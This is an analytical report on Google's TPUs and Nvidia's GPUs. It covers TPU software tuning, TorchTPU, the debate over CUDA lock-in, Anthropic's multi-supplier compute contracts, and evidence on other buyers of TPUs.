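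On GPUs, vLLM divides the cache into pages and puts them wherever memory is free. The attention kernel looks up each page's address and fetches the page. SemiAnalysis explained in November 2025 that TPUs are bad at this kind of scattered access. Google's engineers wrote a different kernel for TPUs, which computes the same attention formula but fetches the data for the next request while the chip is still working on the current one.

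The new kernel then needed tuning. Ibarra and colleagues describe a version that fetched the cached data for about 16,000 tokens at a time and processed it in blocks of the same size. These blocks left almost no room in the TPU's on-chip memory for fetching ahead. When the engineers changed only the processing block size, cutting it to about 4,000 tokens, a small test model sped up from 64,900 to 96,300 tokens per second.

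Another problem was padding. The TPU's vector unit works on rows of 128 numbers and fills shorter rows with zeros, which wasted half the cache for some models. A new layout doubled the usable cache and raised throughput by 16.5% with 128 simultaneous requests, but it made each token about 3% slower when there were few users. The best settings therefore depend on how busy the customer expects the system to be.

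Speeding up one kernel can have little effect on the speed of the whole model. One change for Qwen3.5, the model in SemiAnalysis's September test, made a kernel about 20% faster but raised total throughput by only 0.8% on requests with long inputs, because that kernel accounts for a small part of the work.

Communication between chips needs similarly careful tuning. Google's engineers merged two small exchanges of data into one, which saved about 80 microseconds in each of 58 layers of the DeepSeek-V3 model, or about 4.6 milliseconds each time the model runs. To generate 100 tokens per second for each user, the chips have only 10 milliseconds per token.

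### Google's three attempts at PyTorch

Google's first version of PyTorch for TPUs, PyTorch/XLA, came out in 2020. PyTorch normally runs each operation immediately, which helps programmers find mistakes. PyTorch/XLA instead collected operations and compiled them together. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists other faults in PyTorch/XLA, including very slow compilation and the need to mark by hand which parts of a program to compile.

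Google probably lost an important customer because of these faults. Some of Meta's research teams used PyTorch/XLA heavily from 2020, but it never spread through the company, and Meta's leadership canceled the TPU contracts in 2023, according to SemiAnalysis.

In 2025 Google tried translating PyTorch models into JAX, whose TPU software was more mature. In an announcement published by vLLM, the Google team promised that the new system would run PyTorch models on TPUs without any changes to their code. SemiAnalysis doubted this because the system supported so few models. The translation also caused many problems, and Google is now replacing it.

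The replacement is TorchTPU, which Google and Meta developed. Google introduced it on April 7, 2026, the day after Broadcom disclosed the Anthropic deal, and published the code on October 20, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). TorchTPU treats a TPU as an ordinary PyTorch device. According to Google's *TorchTPU*, the engineers want developers to be able to switch a script to "tpu" and run it without changing its core logic.

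By October, TorchTPU supported about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations. Google had checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, would run on it. Some of Google Cloud's largest customers were using TorchTPU in production. But Simpson warns that changing one line of code won't get the best speed out of a TPU, because the model's shapes and operations may suit GPUs better. Developers can still write their own kernels in Pallas, or in Helion, a higher-level language that produces Pallas code.

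Google's own performance figures are encouraging but limited. 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Google tested training on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips and reached up to 52% utilization with Qwen3-8B. SemiAnalysis assumed 40% when it estimated Anthropic's training costs. But the 52% is Google's best result on a small model, and very large models are usually harder to train efficiently because the chips must exchange more data.

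Inference software was less complete. In September, Google was still optimizing speculative decoding for outside customers. This technique generates the same text faster by having a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them all at once. Google had also added its improvements for Qwen3.5 to vLLM and SGLang, and planned to tune other models, including Kimi K3 and GLM5.3, afterward. Because the completed work covered only one model, Google's claim that it had "neutralized legacy software barriers" overstates the progress.

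### Why the tie to Nvidia could remain strong

Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that Nvidia assigns an "insane" number of engineers to help AI labs with their software. He said these engineers often make a model run 50% faster, or even two or three times as fast. He compared GPUs to Formula One cars, which most people could drive at a hundred miles an hour but few could push to the limit.

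Huang named no customers and gave no measurements, but gains of this size are plausible, given how much tuning has improved results on both kinds of chip. A customer that switched to TPUs would lose Nvidia's help and need Google's engineers, or its own, to replace it. But if Nvidia's engineers can double a laboratory's speed, CUDA's advantage is also limited, because using CUDA alone doesn't get even expert customers the best performance from a GPU.

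His other main argument was the number of Nvidia chips already in use, which he put at several hundred million. Software written for CUDA runs in every large cloud, in a company's own data center or inside a robot. A startup that hasn't chosen a cloud provider can begin on Nvidia's platform and decide later. TPUs offer much less choice of where to run software, though Oracle's plan to rent them out from 2027 should help a little.

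Huang also argued that CUDA is so well tested that when a program fails, the fault is probably in the developer's code. TPU users have had more trouble finding faults. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis criticized Google for not publishing the code of its TPU compiler, its networking libraries or the software that runs programs on the chip, which frustrated even advanced users. Publishing TorchTPU addresses only part of this criticism, because TorchTPU passes programs to the XLA compiler.

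### Why the largest buyers may not care

Dwarkesh Patel objected that the biggest customers can manage without CUDA. About 60% of Nvidia's revenue came from five hyperscalers, and companies of that size write their own kernels anyway to get the last few percent of performance. OpenAI, which relied mainly on GPUs, developed Triton for writing kernels and replaced some of Nvidia's libraries with its own.

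Huang replied that most of the GPUs in hyperscalers' data centers serve outside customers, who choose Nvidia because so much software runs on its chips. Patel suspected that most of this rented computing went to a few AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that could make other chips work. Huang disagreed, saying there were tens of thousands of AI companies. Neither gave figures for how much computing those few labs rent, which matters more here than the number of companies.

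### Models shaped to their chips

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued in a Sequoia podcast interview, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, that developers stay on Nvidia's chips less because of CUDA than because of the models themselves. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, chose the sizes of the subnetworks in its V3 model to suit Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and those in V4 to suit Blackwell and a Huawei chip. Patel considers the TPU an "amazing chip", but says that TPUs "suck at running DeepSeek".

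The arithmetic partly supports him. One of the grids in DeepSeek's attention step is 192 numbers wide. If the compiler pads it to 256, a quarter of Ironwood's array does no useful work. Ibarra and colleagues report that getting a model to run well on TPUs takes weeks if its grids fit the array. A model whose grids fit badly needs new kernels before it can perform as well on a TPU as on a GPU.

The network between the chips matters too. Nvidia links the GPUs in a rack through switches, while a message between two TPUs may have to pass through several other chips. A model design that sends many messages between distant chips will therefore suit one network better than the other. According to Dylan Patel, OpenAI's models use a smaller fraction of their weights for each token than Anthropic's do. He thinks using TPUs could be a terrible decision for OpenAI, and training on GPUs an equally bad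 one for Anthropic or Google.

His claims about unpublished models are hard to check, and he gave no test results for DeepSeek on TPUs. The September test is also inconclusive because Google chose the model, and Ibarra and colleagues think it sensible for Google to start with models that suit its chips. However, Anthropic offers Claude on three kinds of chip, so a good engineering team can limit the penalty.

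This argument affects customers differently depending on whether they train their own models. A company that uses open models has to accept their shapes, and most of the leading open models come from developers who work with GPUs. Dylan Patel suggests that Google could respond by releasing better open models. A laboratory that trains its own models can choose shapes that suit TPUs from the start, but moving back to Nvidia then becomes harder. It can choose again each time it designs a new model.

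### Anthropic's software for using many chips

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has built a "proprietary orchestration layer", which decides which chips run which work across its cloud providers. The software works with Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that it took "years of significant investment to build" and that Anthropic credits it with lowering costs and reducing the company's dependence on any one supplier.

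Anthropic's prospectus is partly an advertisement for its shares and gives no figure for the savings, but the company's use of so many chips makes the basic claim credible. Besides software that assigns work, Anthropic needs a version of Claude that runs well on a TPU or a Trainium chip before it can send requests there, so its engineers have to do some of the kernel work several times. In return, Anthropic can move work to whichever chips are cheap or available, and it has little reason to stay with Nvidia for the software.

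### What it means for companies with fewer engineers

The cost of adapting software to TPUs is roughly the same whether a company uses a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, while the savings grow with the amount of computing. Suppose the work takes ten engineers a year at $500,000 each, or $5 million in total, and TPUs then cut the computing bill by 20%. A company that spends $25 million a year on computing would recover the cost in one year, while one that spends $1 million a year would need 25 years.

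Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini. If it saved 20% on a tenth of that, it would recover $5 million in about four days. Even if the work cost a hundred times as much, the savings would cover it in a little more than a year.

Smaller companies can avoid most of this work if somebody else does it. Once Google has tuned a model in vLLM, every vLLM user can benefit, but they have to wait until then. In September the developers of vLLM and SGLang mostly supported new models on Nvidia's chips on the day of release, with passable support for AMD's. Ibarra and colleagues expect TorchTPU to become stable enough for TPUs to get release-day support too.

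AMD's experience shows how much depends on such support. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* compared Nvidia's and AMD's chips on the same serving engine, SGLang. At 90 tokens per second per user, Nvidia's chips performed more than 20 times better. Differences between the chips and the choice of that speed for the comparison may explain some of the gap. But a small company that relies on SGLang is limited to the performance it delivers, even if the chip could do more with better software.

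### Can AI write the new kernels?

AI coding tools are well suited to writing kernels because the results are easy to check. A program can run the old and new kernels on the same numbers, compare the answers and time both. When Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang about using AI this way, Huang said that Nvidia already uses "a ton of AI" to write its own kernels. Dylan Patel believes that AI's skill at coding has removed at least part of Nvidia's software advantage. In October, Google released a set of AI agents that help developers move their programs to TPUs and fix errors along the way, Сизов reports.

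Neither Patel nor Huang gave a figure for how much time or money AI saves, and launching a tool doesn't show that it works well. Engineers spent hundreds of hours tuning models for Ironwood in 2026, when capable coding models were widely available. This suggests that AI had not made the work trivial, though it might have taken far longer without AI.

If AI does make kernels much easier to write, TPUs should gain more than Nvidia, because developers have already written most of the kernels they need for GPUs. Better kernels may also recover some of the capacity that padding wastes, but they can't fully solve the problem of shape, because changing the grids themselves means training a new model.

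## How much does Anthropic still rely on Nvidia, and why?

Anthropic depended heavily on Nvidia's GPUs in 2026, and it signed its largest known contracts for them after the TPU deal. In the third quarter, about half of its computing bill probably went to one company that rents it Nvidia hardware. But its firmest long-term contracts are mostly for TPUs, and in 2027 either side will be able to end its most expensive GPU contracts at short notice.

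Anthropic said in its April 6 announcement that it runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs as well as on TPUs so that it can match each job to the most suitable chip and give customers a more resilient service. Its prospectus gives more detail on the balance among the three, but mostly by supplier rather than by chip.

### What Anthropic has promised each supplier

Most of the figures below come from the October 26 prospectus and the November 2 amendment, as reported by Zinner and in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The AMD figure comes from Forkast.

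| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Period | Must Anthropic pay if it uses less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | TPUs, possibly some Nvidia GPUs | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes |
| Amazon | Trainium, possibly some Nvidia GPUs | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Probably Nvidia GPUs | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Yes, for capacity Microsoft delivers |
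| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Only until either side ends the contracts |
| Broadcom | TPUs | $125.2 billion | Five-year leases | Yes, with one unclear exception |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | 2 gigawatts | | Depends on price, financing and other terms |

Google and Amazon have the firmest claims on Anthropic's spending. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it has to pay the difference, with some exceptions. It can leave either contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Microsoft's contract is almost as strict, but Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Broadcom is the exception, because its deal includes an undefined condition about Anthropic's "continued commercial success".

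The SpaceX contracts are much less binding. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end one of them on 90 days' notice from January 2027 and the other from March, so Anthropic may pay far less than $120.5 billion.

Several smaller contracts also involve Nvidia's chips, including the Vera Rubin deals with Nscale and Lambda. CoreWeave has a multi-year contract worth a reported $6.8 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Some of this capacity may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nscale only has to make its "best efforts" to find financing, and that $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its site.

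### Why the reported totals range from $542 billion to $901 billion

Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion adds $417 billion of signed deals to the estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs from 2028 to 2031. Forlini dates the signed deals to the end of 2025, but most of them must be newer, because Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases on that date at a combined $105 billion or so. Forlini lists the Broadcom leases separately, so Forlini's total probably excludes them.

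*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at up to $750 billion. The total includes at least $475 billion for cloud computing, of which $389.9 billion is for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, plus deals to lease chips. Adding the Broadcom leases and the upper estimate for later TPUs to the $475 billion gives almost exactly $750 billion, so Kahn's total probably includes both. It also includes the full value of the SpaceX contracts, although they could be ended early.

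*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which also draw on the October prospectus, put the total at about $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub's figures could explain a total of that size. On June 30, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, and later agreements added about $245 billion. These amounts sum to about $832 billion, but they overlap, so the real total was lower.

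On November 2, Anthropic gave its own total, which Rijo reports was about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A second amendment, Anthropic's *S-1/A-2*, raised the total to $900.9 billion on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that is due by the end of 2030.

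The November totals are the most complete, but Anthropic may not have to pay the full amount. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or can be cancelled. But adding the estimate for the 2028–2031 TPUs would bring the total above $1 trillion.

None of these totals shows how much Anthropic will spend on Nvidia's chips, partly because they also cover buildings and power. The dollar amounts in the table above are more useful and add up to $521.9 billion. SpaceX and Microsoft account for $165.4 billion of this, nearly all of it probably for Nvidia GPUs, and the Broadcom leases add $125.2 billion for TPUs. The other $231.3 billion is for Google and Amazon. Outsiders can't split it by chip because both companies rent out Nvidia's GPUs alongside their own accelerators, but most of it is probably for TPUs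 and Trainium, which Google and Amazon have more reason to promote.

Nvidia's accounts don't show how much Anthropic relies on its GPUs. Anthropic mostly rents GPUs from companies that own them, so it usually isn't Nvidia's direct customer. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Nvidia did not name Anthropic in any of its 2026 SEC filings.

### How Anthropic's use of Nvidia grew

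On November 18, 2025, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In the same agreement, Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Some of Nvidia's money returns to it, because Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing and Microsoft buys GPUs from Nvidia.

Part of each investment came in a February 2026 funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. At that valuation, Nvidia's full $10 billion would have bought about 2.6% of the company. Anthropic's minimum payment to Microsoft has since grown to $44.9 billion, about 50% more than it originally committed.

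The larger change came in May 2026, weeks after the TPU deal, when Anthropic agreed to buy computing capacity from SpaceX. Elon Musk's rocket company also owns data centers and develops the Grok models through a subsidiary, SpaceXAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total. The companies kept adding to the deal until October. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026, when the bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month.

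At full delivery, Anthropic will pay roughly $37 billion a year for SpaceX's GPUs. That is more than its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, which average about $34 billion a year by Sean's calculation. Sean puts the Broadcom leases at an average of about $25 billion a year.

SpaceX's results give the best indication of how much Anthropic already spends on Nvidia hardware. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX took in $5.03 billion from a customer it calls only "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. If so, about 51% of Anthropic's computing expense for the quarter went to SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors cautions that neither company's filings confirm the connection. However, SpaceX's figure is very close to what Anthropic spent on short-term computing that quarter.

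Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing could be lower than its share of the bill, because short-term capacity is more expensive. Suppose SpaceX's GPUs cost twice as much as Anthropic's other chips for the same amount of computing. Spending half of the bill on them would then buy only a third of the computing. GPUs that Anthropic rents from other companies would raise Nvidia's share.

Not all of this spending brings new sales to Nvidia. SpaceX began supplying capacity in May and June, so it must already have owned the first GPUs that Anthropic used. Nvidia benefits if SpaceX buys more GPUs to serve Anthropic or to replace the ones it rents out. The contracts with Nscale and Lambda lead more directly to new sales, because Vera Rubin is new and those companies have to buy the systems before renting them out.

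### Why Anthropic buys from so many suppliers

Speed best explains the SpaceX contracts. The TPUs from the April deal don't start arriving until 2027, but Anthropic said the SpaceX deal would substantially increase its capacity "in the near term". According to its prospectus, as reported by Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs before. It was therefore willing to pay a high price for capacity it could use immediately.

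Anthropic also says it can replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open. Cape Fear Advisors assumes the SpaceX contracts would end first. This is reasonable, since they are expensive and relatively easy to end, but Anthropic has not named SpaceX as the supplier it would drop.

The short notice period is weaker evidence that Anthropic wanted only a stopgap. Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's", according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Under the original terms, either company could give notice from about August 2026. The later agreements moved that date to January 2027, so the arrangement has become longer as well as larger. Speed also doesn't fully explain Anthropic's Vera Rubin contracts. The contract for computing in Norway lasts six years, which is too long for a stopgap until next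 year's TPUs arrive.

One plausible reason Anthropic still uses GPUs is that different chips suit different work, but this is hard to check. A company with both could save money by using Nvidia's Rubin GPUs for very fast responses and TPUs for serving many users at moderate speeds. But a company short of computing can't be very selective about what it rents, so this reason probably explains how Anthropic uses its chips better than why it bought so many kinds.

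Anthropic's research could be another reason to keep GPUs. Downing reports that most of Anthropic's computing expense in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If Jensen Huang is right that inventing new algorithms requires a very programmable chip, some of that research may suit GPUs better. But TPUs can also train large models, and the expense figures don't show which chips Anthropic used for research or for serving customers.

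Anthropic should also be able to bargain better because Claude runs on four kinds of chip. Its strategy is to secure data centers early while "deferring larger accelerator investments". Global Data Center Hub points out that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished, so several suppliers can compete to supply them.

There is less evidence that this bargaining power has saved Anthropic money. It paid a premium in the third quarter despite having many alternatives, presumably because none had enough capacity. It also can't credibly threaten to leave Google before July 2033 or Amazon before April 2036. It can still bargain over purchases above its minimum commitments, which leaves a lot to negotiate if its computing needs keep growing.

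Resilience is a stronger argument, since three of Anthropic's main suppliers also compete with it. Forlini quotes a warning in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". Suppliers can also deliver late. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule, Sean reports.

But adding suppliers can create new risks. SpaceX competes with Anthropic too, and it could give notice in January 2027 and withdraw part of its capacity by early April. Anthropic might not have enough new TPUs by then to replace that capacity. Using several kinds of chip also gives little protection against a disruption at TSMC, because both Nvidia and Google depend on it.

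The suppliers' investments give Anthropic incentives to use several companies' chips. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered up to $20 billion more, depending partly on Anthropic's revenue and partly on conditions in certain computing contracts. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of shares under an April agreement and offered another $15 billion, which it will release as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. AMD plans to invest up to $5 billion alongside its 2 gigawatts of GPUs.

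The November 2025 agreement fits Huang's view that suppliers win Anthropic's business by investing in it, because Microsoft and Nvidia offered to invest up to $15 billion alongside Anthropic's $30 billion of purchases. The SpaceX contracts don't fit that view, because SpaceX will receive the largest monthly payments even though Zinner does not list it among the suppliers that finance Anthropic.

The investors also have limited power to dictate which chips Anthropic uses. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. The investors may not want to dictate the choice anyway. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. If Nvidia's GPUs help Anthropic grow, Amazon may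 gain more as a shareholder than it loses as a seller of Trainium.

Anthropic also needs its suppliers' money less than it did in 2025. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sean. Its November stock market listing then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Supplier investments probably influenced the 2025 agreements more than they will influence Anthropic's next ones.

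### Forecasts of Nvidia's share

In September 2026, Peterson of 22V Research, which sells analysis to institutional investors, forecast that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing capacity would peak in 2027. He expected Broadcom's custom chips, which for Anthropic are TPUs, to make up more than 70% of that capacity by the end of the decade. His forecast drew on announced deals and on Broadcom's statement that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. He warned that the timing could be imprecise.

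The forecast also came out before the prospectus and the last of the SpaceX agreements. If Anthropic keeps all of SpaceX's GPUs into 2029, Nvidia's share could peak later or fall more slowly. If either company gives notice in January 2027, the peak could come in the first few months of that year. Late TPU deliveries would delay the peak.

A fall in Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing capacity would not necessarily mean fewer Nvidia GPUs. Peterson expects Anthropic's total capacity to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. If TPUs made up 70% of 30 gigawatts, 9 gigawatts would remain for Nvidia, Amazon and AMD. Even if Nvidia got only a third of that, its 3 gigawatts would exceed Anthropic's entire capacity at the start of 2026.

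### More GPUs now, a larger share of TPUs later

Anthropic is using more Nvidia chips even as it shifts toward TPUs. After the April deal, it went on to rent Nvidia GPUs on a much larger scale. But its contracts bind it more firmly to TPUs. Of the amounts in the table that Anthropic must generally pay even if it uses less, only Microsoft's $44.9 billion is probably for Nvidia GPUs. The Broadcom leases alone commit $125.2 billion to TPUs, and Google's minimum probably adds much more.

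So far, Anthropic has made its largest long-term commitments to TPUs and has used Nvidia's GPUs partly to cover shortages. Google and Broadcom also offered it financing on a scale that Nvidia did not, so these commitments don't prove that Anthropic considers TPUs the better chip. The SpaceX notice periods in early 2027 will provide better evidence. If Anthropic gives up those GPUs as cheaper TPUs arrive, they were mainly a stopgap. If it keeps them, the reason will be less clear, because it might prefer them for some work or might still need every chip it can get.

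## Is Anthropic an exception, or are other large buyers turning to TPUs?

Anthropic probably accounts for more than two-thirds of the TPU capacity that companies other than Google have committed to buy or rent. Other large buyers began to show interest in 2026, but the evidence is mostly plans and press reports, and their order sizes are not public.

### Huang's argument

On April 15, 2026, nine days after Broadcom disclosed the deal, Dwarkesh Patel published his interview with Jensen Huang. Patel asked why Anthropic and Google used so many other accelerators if Nvidia's offered the best value. "Anthropic is a unique instance, not a trend," Huang replied. He said TPU growth was "100% Anthropic", and that the same was true of Amazon's Trainium.

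Huang attributed Anthropic's choice to its early need for money. He said that building a leading AI laboratory cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and that no venture capital firm would have risked that much. Google and Amazon did invest, and in return Anthropic used their computing. Huang said his mistake, which he called "my miss", was assuming that AI labs could raise money from venture capitalists as other startups do. Patel objected that Nvidia had been earning plenty of money for years. Huang answered that Nvidia had never made outside investments on that scale and had not realized it needed to.

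He also gave reasons why few others would follow. He argued that a company using custom accelerators usually has to run them itself, because their designers didn't make them flexible enough for others to operate. A cloud company renting out chips needs customers in many industries, he said, and Nvidia has the most. He added that companies had canceled many custom chips, and that only Nvidia delivered a big improvement every year.

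Patel brought up OpenAI, which had made deals with AMD and was developing its own accelerator. Huang said OpenAI was still "vastly Nvidia" and that he didn't mind customers trying other chips, because it showed them how good Nvidia's were.

Google's investment in Anthropic explains Anthropic's first use of TPUs better than it explains the April deal. Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic five months earlier, and Anthropic still ordered 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs. Cost, the shortage of GPUs and Broadcom's financing may all have contributed, and any of them could attract another buyer. Google has also matched Nvidia's yearly pace of chip releases, introducing new TPUs every year since 2024.

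### Google's own TPUs

Google is the largest user of TPUs and its own needs are growing fast, so the claim that all TPU growth comes from Anthropic is not literally true. Patel pointed out that TPUs do most of Google's computing. According to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of Alphabet's October earnings call, customers were sending almost 32 billion tokens a minute through the API for Google's own models, more than four times as many as a year earlier. More efficient chips and software probably handled part of the increase, so the number of TPUs did not necessarily quadruple.

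Huang may have meant only sales to outside customers. Google has run its own services on TPUs since 2015, so Nvidia never had most of that business. But if Google's services grow faster than the rest of the industry, Nvidia's share of the world's computing still falls, even if Nvidia loses no customers.

### The evidence for each buyer

By late October 2026, the public evidence on outside customers looked like this:

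| Buyer | What it has done or plans to do | Type of evidence | Disclosed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leases TPUs through Broadcom and rents them from Google | Signed contracts | $125.2 billion in leases, plus at least $121.3 billion with Google Cloud |
| Oracle | Will offer TPUs on its cloud from 2027 | Joint announcement with Google | None |
| Meta | Held talks about TPUs for its own data centers | Press reports | "Billions" |
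| OpenAI | Plans to buy TPUs | Press reports and a job listing | None |
| Crux AI | Will offer TPU systems to its customers | Statement by Google | None |
| Financial firms | Use TPUs, mostly through Google's cloud | Statement by Google | None |

Of the new buyers, Oracle has made the clearest public commitment. At Oracle's conference on October 27, it and Google announced that they plan to bring TPUs to Oracle Cloud in 2027. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, reports that Oracle will offer both the TPU 8t and the TPU 8i, but EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) says the companies had not disclosed the models, price or capacity. It reports only that the rollout would expand over several years.

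Oracle will need Google's networking technology as well as its chips. According to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026), the TPUs will exchange data over Google's own links, some of which use tiny mirrors to direct light, while Oracle's network will connect the TPUs to the rest of the data center. If this works, it will be evidence against Huang's view that other companies can't easily operate custom accelerators.

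Oracle's plan is weaker evidence of how many customers want TPUs, because Oracle will rent the chips out. Parekh, citing The Information, reports that the users will be large customers that Oracle and Google share, but nobody has named them. OpenAI is an obvious candidate because Oracle supplies much of its data center capacity. If OpenAI is the main user, Oracle's purchase and OpenAI's reported plan may partly reflect the same demand.

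**OpenAI.** The evidence that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs comes mainly from one or two unnamed people. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) each cite one person familiar with the matter, possibly the same one. Bloomberg reports that the final terms were not yet known and that both companies declined to comment.

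According to Parekh, OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead the optimization of its most advanced models for training and inference on TPUs. The advertisement is better evidence in one respect, because it comes from OpenAI itself. But an engineering team costs very little compared with a large chip order, so OpenAI could hire one just to keep the option open.

OpenAI's history with TPUs is a reason for caution. Parekh recalls that OpenAI began renting them through Google's cloud in 2025. OpenAI then made a new deal with Nvidia and said it had no current plans to use TPUs. News of a TPU purchase could help OpenAI bargain with Nvidia again.

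Huang suggested that Nvidia lost Anthropic because it failed to invest early. That explanation will look weaker if OpenAI does buy TPUs in large numbers, because Nvidia has invested heavily in OpenAI.

**Meta.** Meta is one of Nvidia's biggest customers, so its adopting TPUs would be important. In November 2025 it was reportedly discussing TPUs for its own data centers, and Parekh includes it in an October 2026 chart of Google's TPU customers, without giving an amount. Meta also helped Google develop its TorchTPU software, which suggests it is interested in using the chips. But it canceled its TPU contracts in 2023, and it is developing its own accelerators with Broadcom.

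Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told investors in October that Google had more than 100 "significant TPU customers", Haranas reports, but he didn't define "significant". These customers usually start by renting TPUs in Google's cloud, and Google hopes some will later buy whole systems. Kurian named AI labs, capital markets firms and financial institutions among the sources of demand. Trading firms are plausible customers because many employ programmers who can tune software for an unfamiliar chip.

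Google has also signed an agreement with Crux AI, an AI infrastructure company that will offer TPU systems to its own customers. Smaller clouds like this are not always independent sources of demand. Fluidstack, for example, runs TPU data centers but is leasing space at several of them to Anthropic.

### What Alphabet says about TPU sales

Alphabet's statements show that TPU sales are growing but don't give their size. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kurian called sales of TPU systems for other companies' data centers, which exclude rentals in Google's own cloud, "a meaningful contributor" to this growth. He said that growth without them was "very, very strong", according to Haranas.

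Both remarks are consistent with a wide range of TPU sales. If Google sold $2 billion of TPU systems that quarter, the rest of its cloud business grew by 89%, compared with 70% if it sold $5 billion. An executive could call either rate very strong.

According to MarketBeat (2026), Alphabet told investors in April that it expected most of the revenue from its first hardware orders to arrive in 2027. In October it still expected system sales to rise markedly in 2027, 网易 reports. Kurian added that customers had already signed contracts for all of Google's stock of TPU parts and systems.

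Alphabet has not named the customers behind these contracts. Anthropic gets its leased TPUs through Broadcom, so Google's own system sales may go largely to other companies, which would be good evidence of wider demand. But Anthropic also buys from Google directly, so some of these systems could be for Anthropic.

Google Cloud's backlog, the value of contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, doesn't show whether other large buyers are turning to TPUs either. The backlog stood at $561 billion, according to NetEase, and the $114.5 billion minimum in Anthropic's October prospectus would be about a fifth of that. The rest covers everything Google Cloud sells, including storage, security software, access to Gemini and time on Nvidia's GPUs.

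### How much outside demand is Anthropic's?

A rough estimate has to combine Anthropic's published commitments with guesses about other buyers. If 80% of Anthropic's minimum payment to Google Cloud is for TPUs, Anthropic has committed about $222 billion to TPUs, including the Broadcom leases. This total excludes the uncommitted $125 billion to $150 billion for later TPUs.

For the other buyers, suppose 100 customers have committed an average of $200 million each, and Meta and Oracle have committed $10 billion each. Suppose also that OpenAI buys $60 billion worth of TPUs, a tenth of what it has reportedly promised to spend on Nvidia's servers.

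| Buyers counted besides Anthropic | Their total | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 smaller customers | $20 billion | 92% |
| The same, plus Meta and Oracle | $40 billion | 85% |
| The same, plus OpenAI | $100 billion | 69% |

Anthropic's share in the last row depends on the guess that Oracle ordered $10 billion of TPUs. If Oracle ordered $50 billion instead, the share would fall from 69% to 61%. If Oracle bought its TPUs mainly for OpenAI, the last row would count some of the same chips twice, and Anthropic's share would be higher than 69%. The contracts run for different periods, so these are shares of promised spending, not of the chips in use in any one year.

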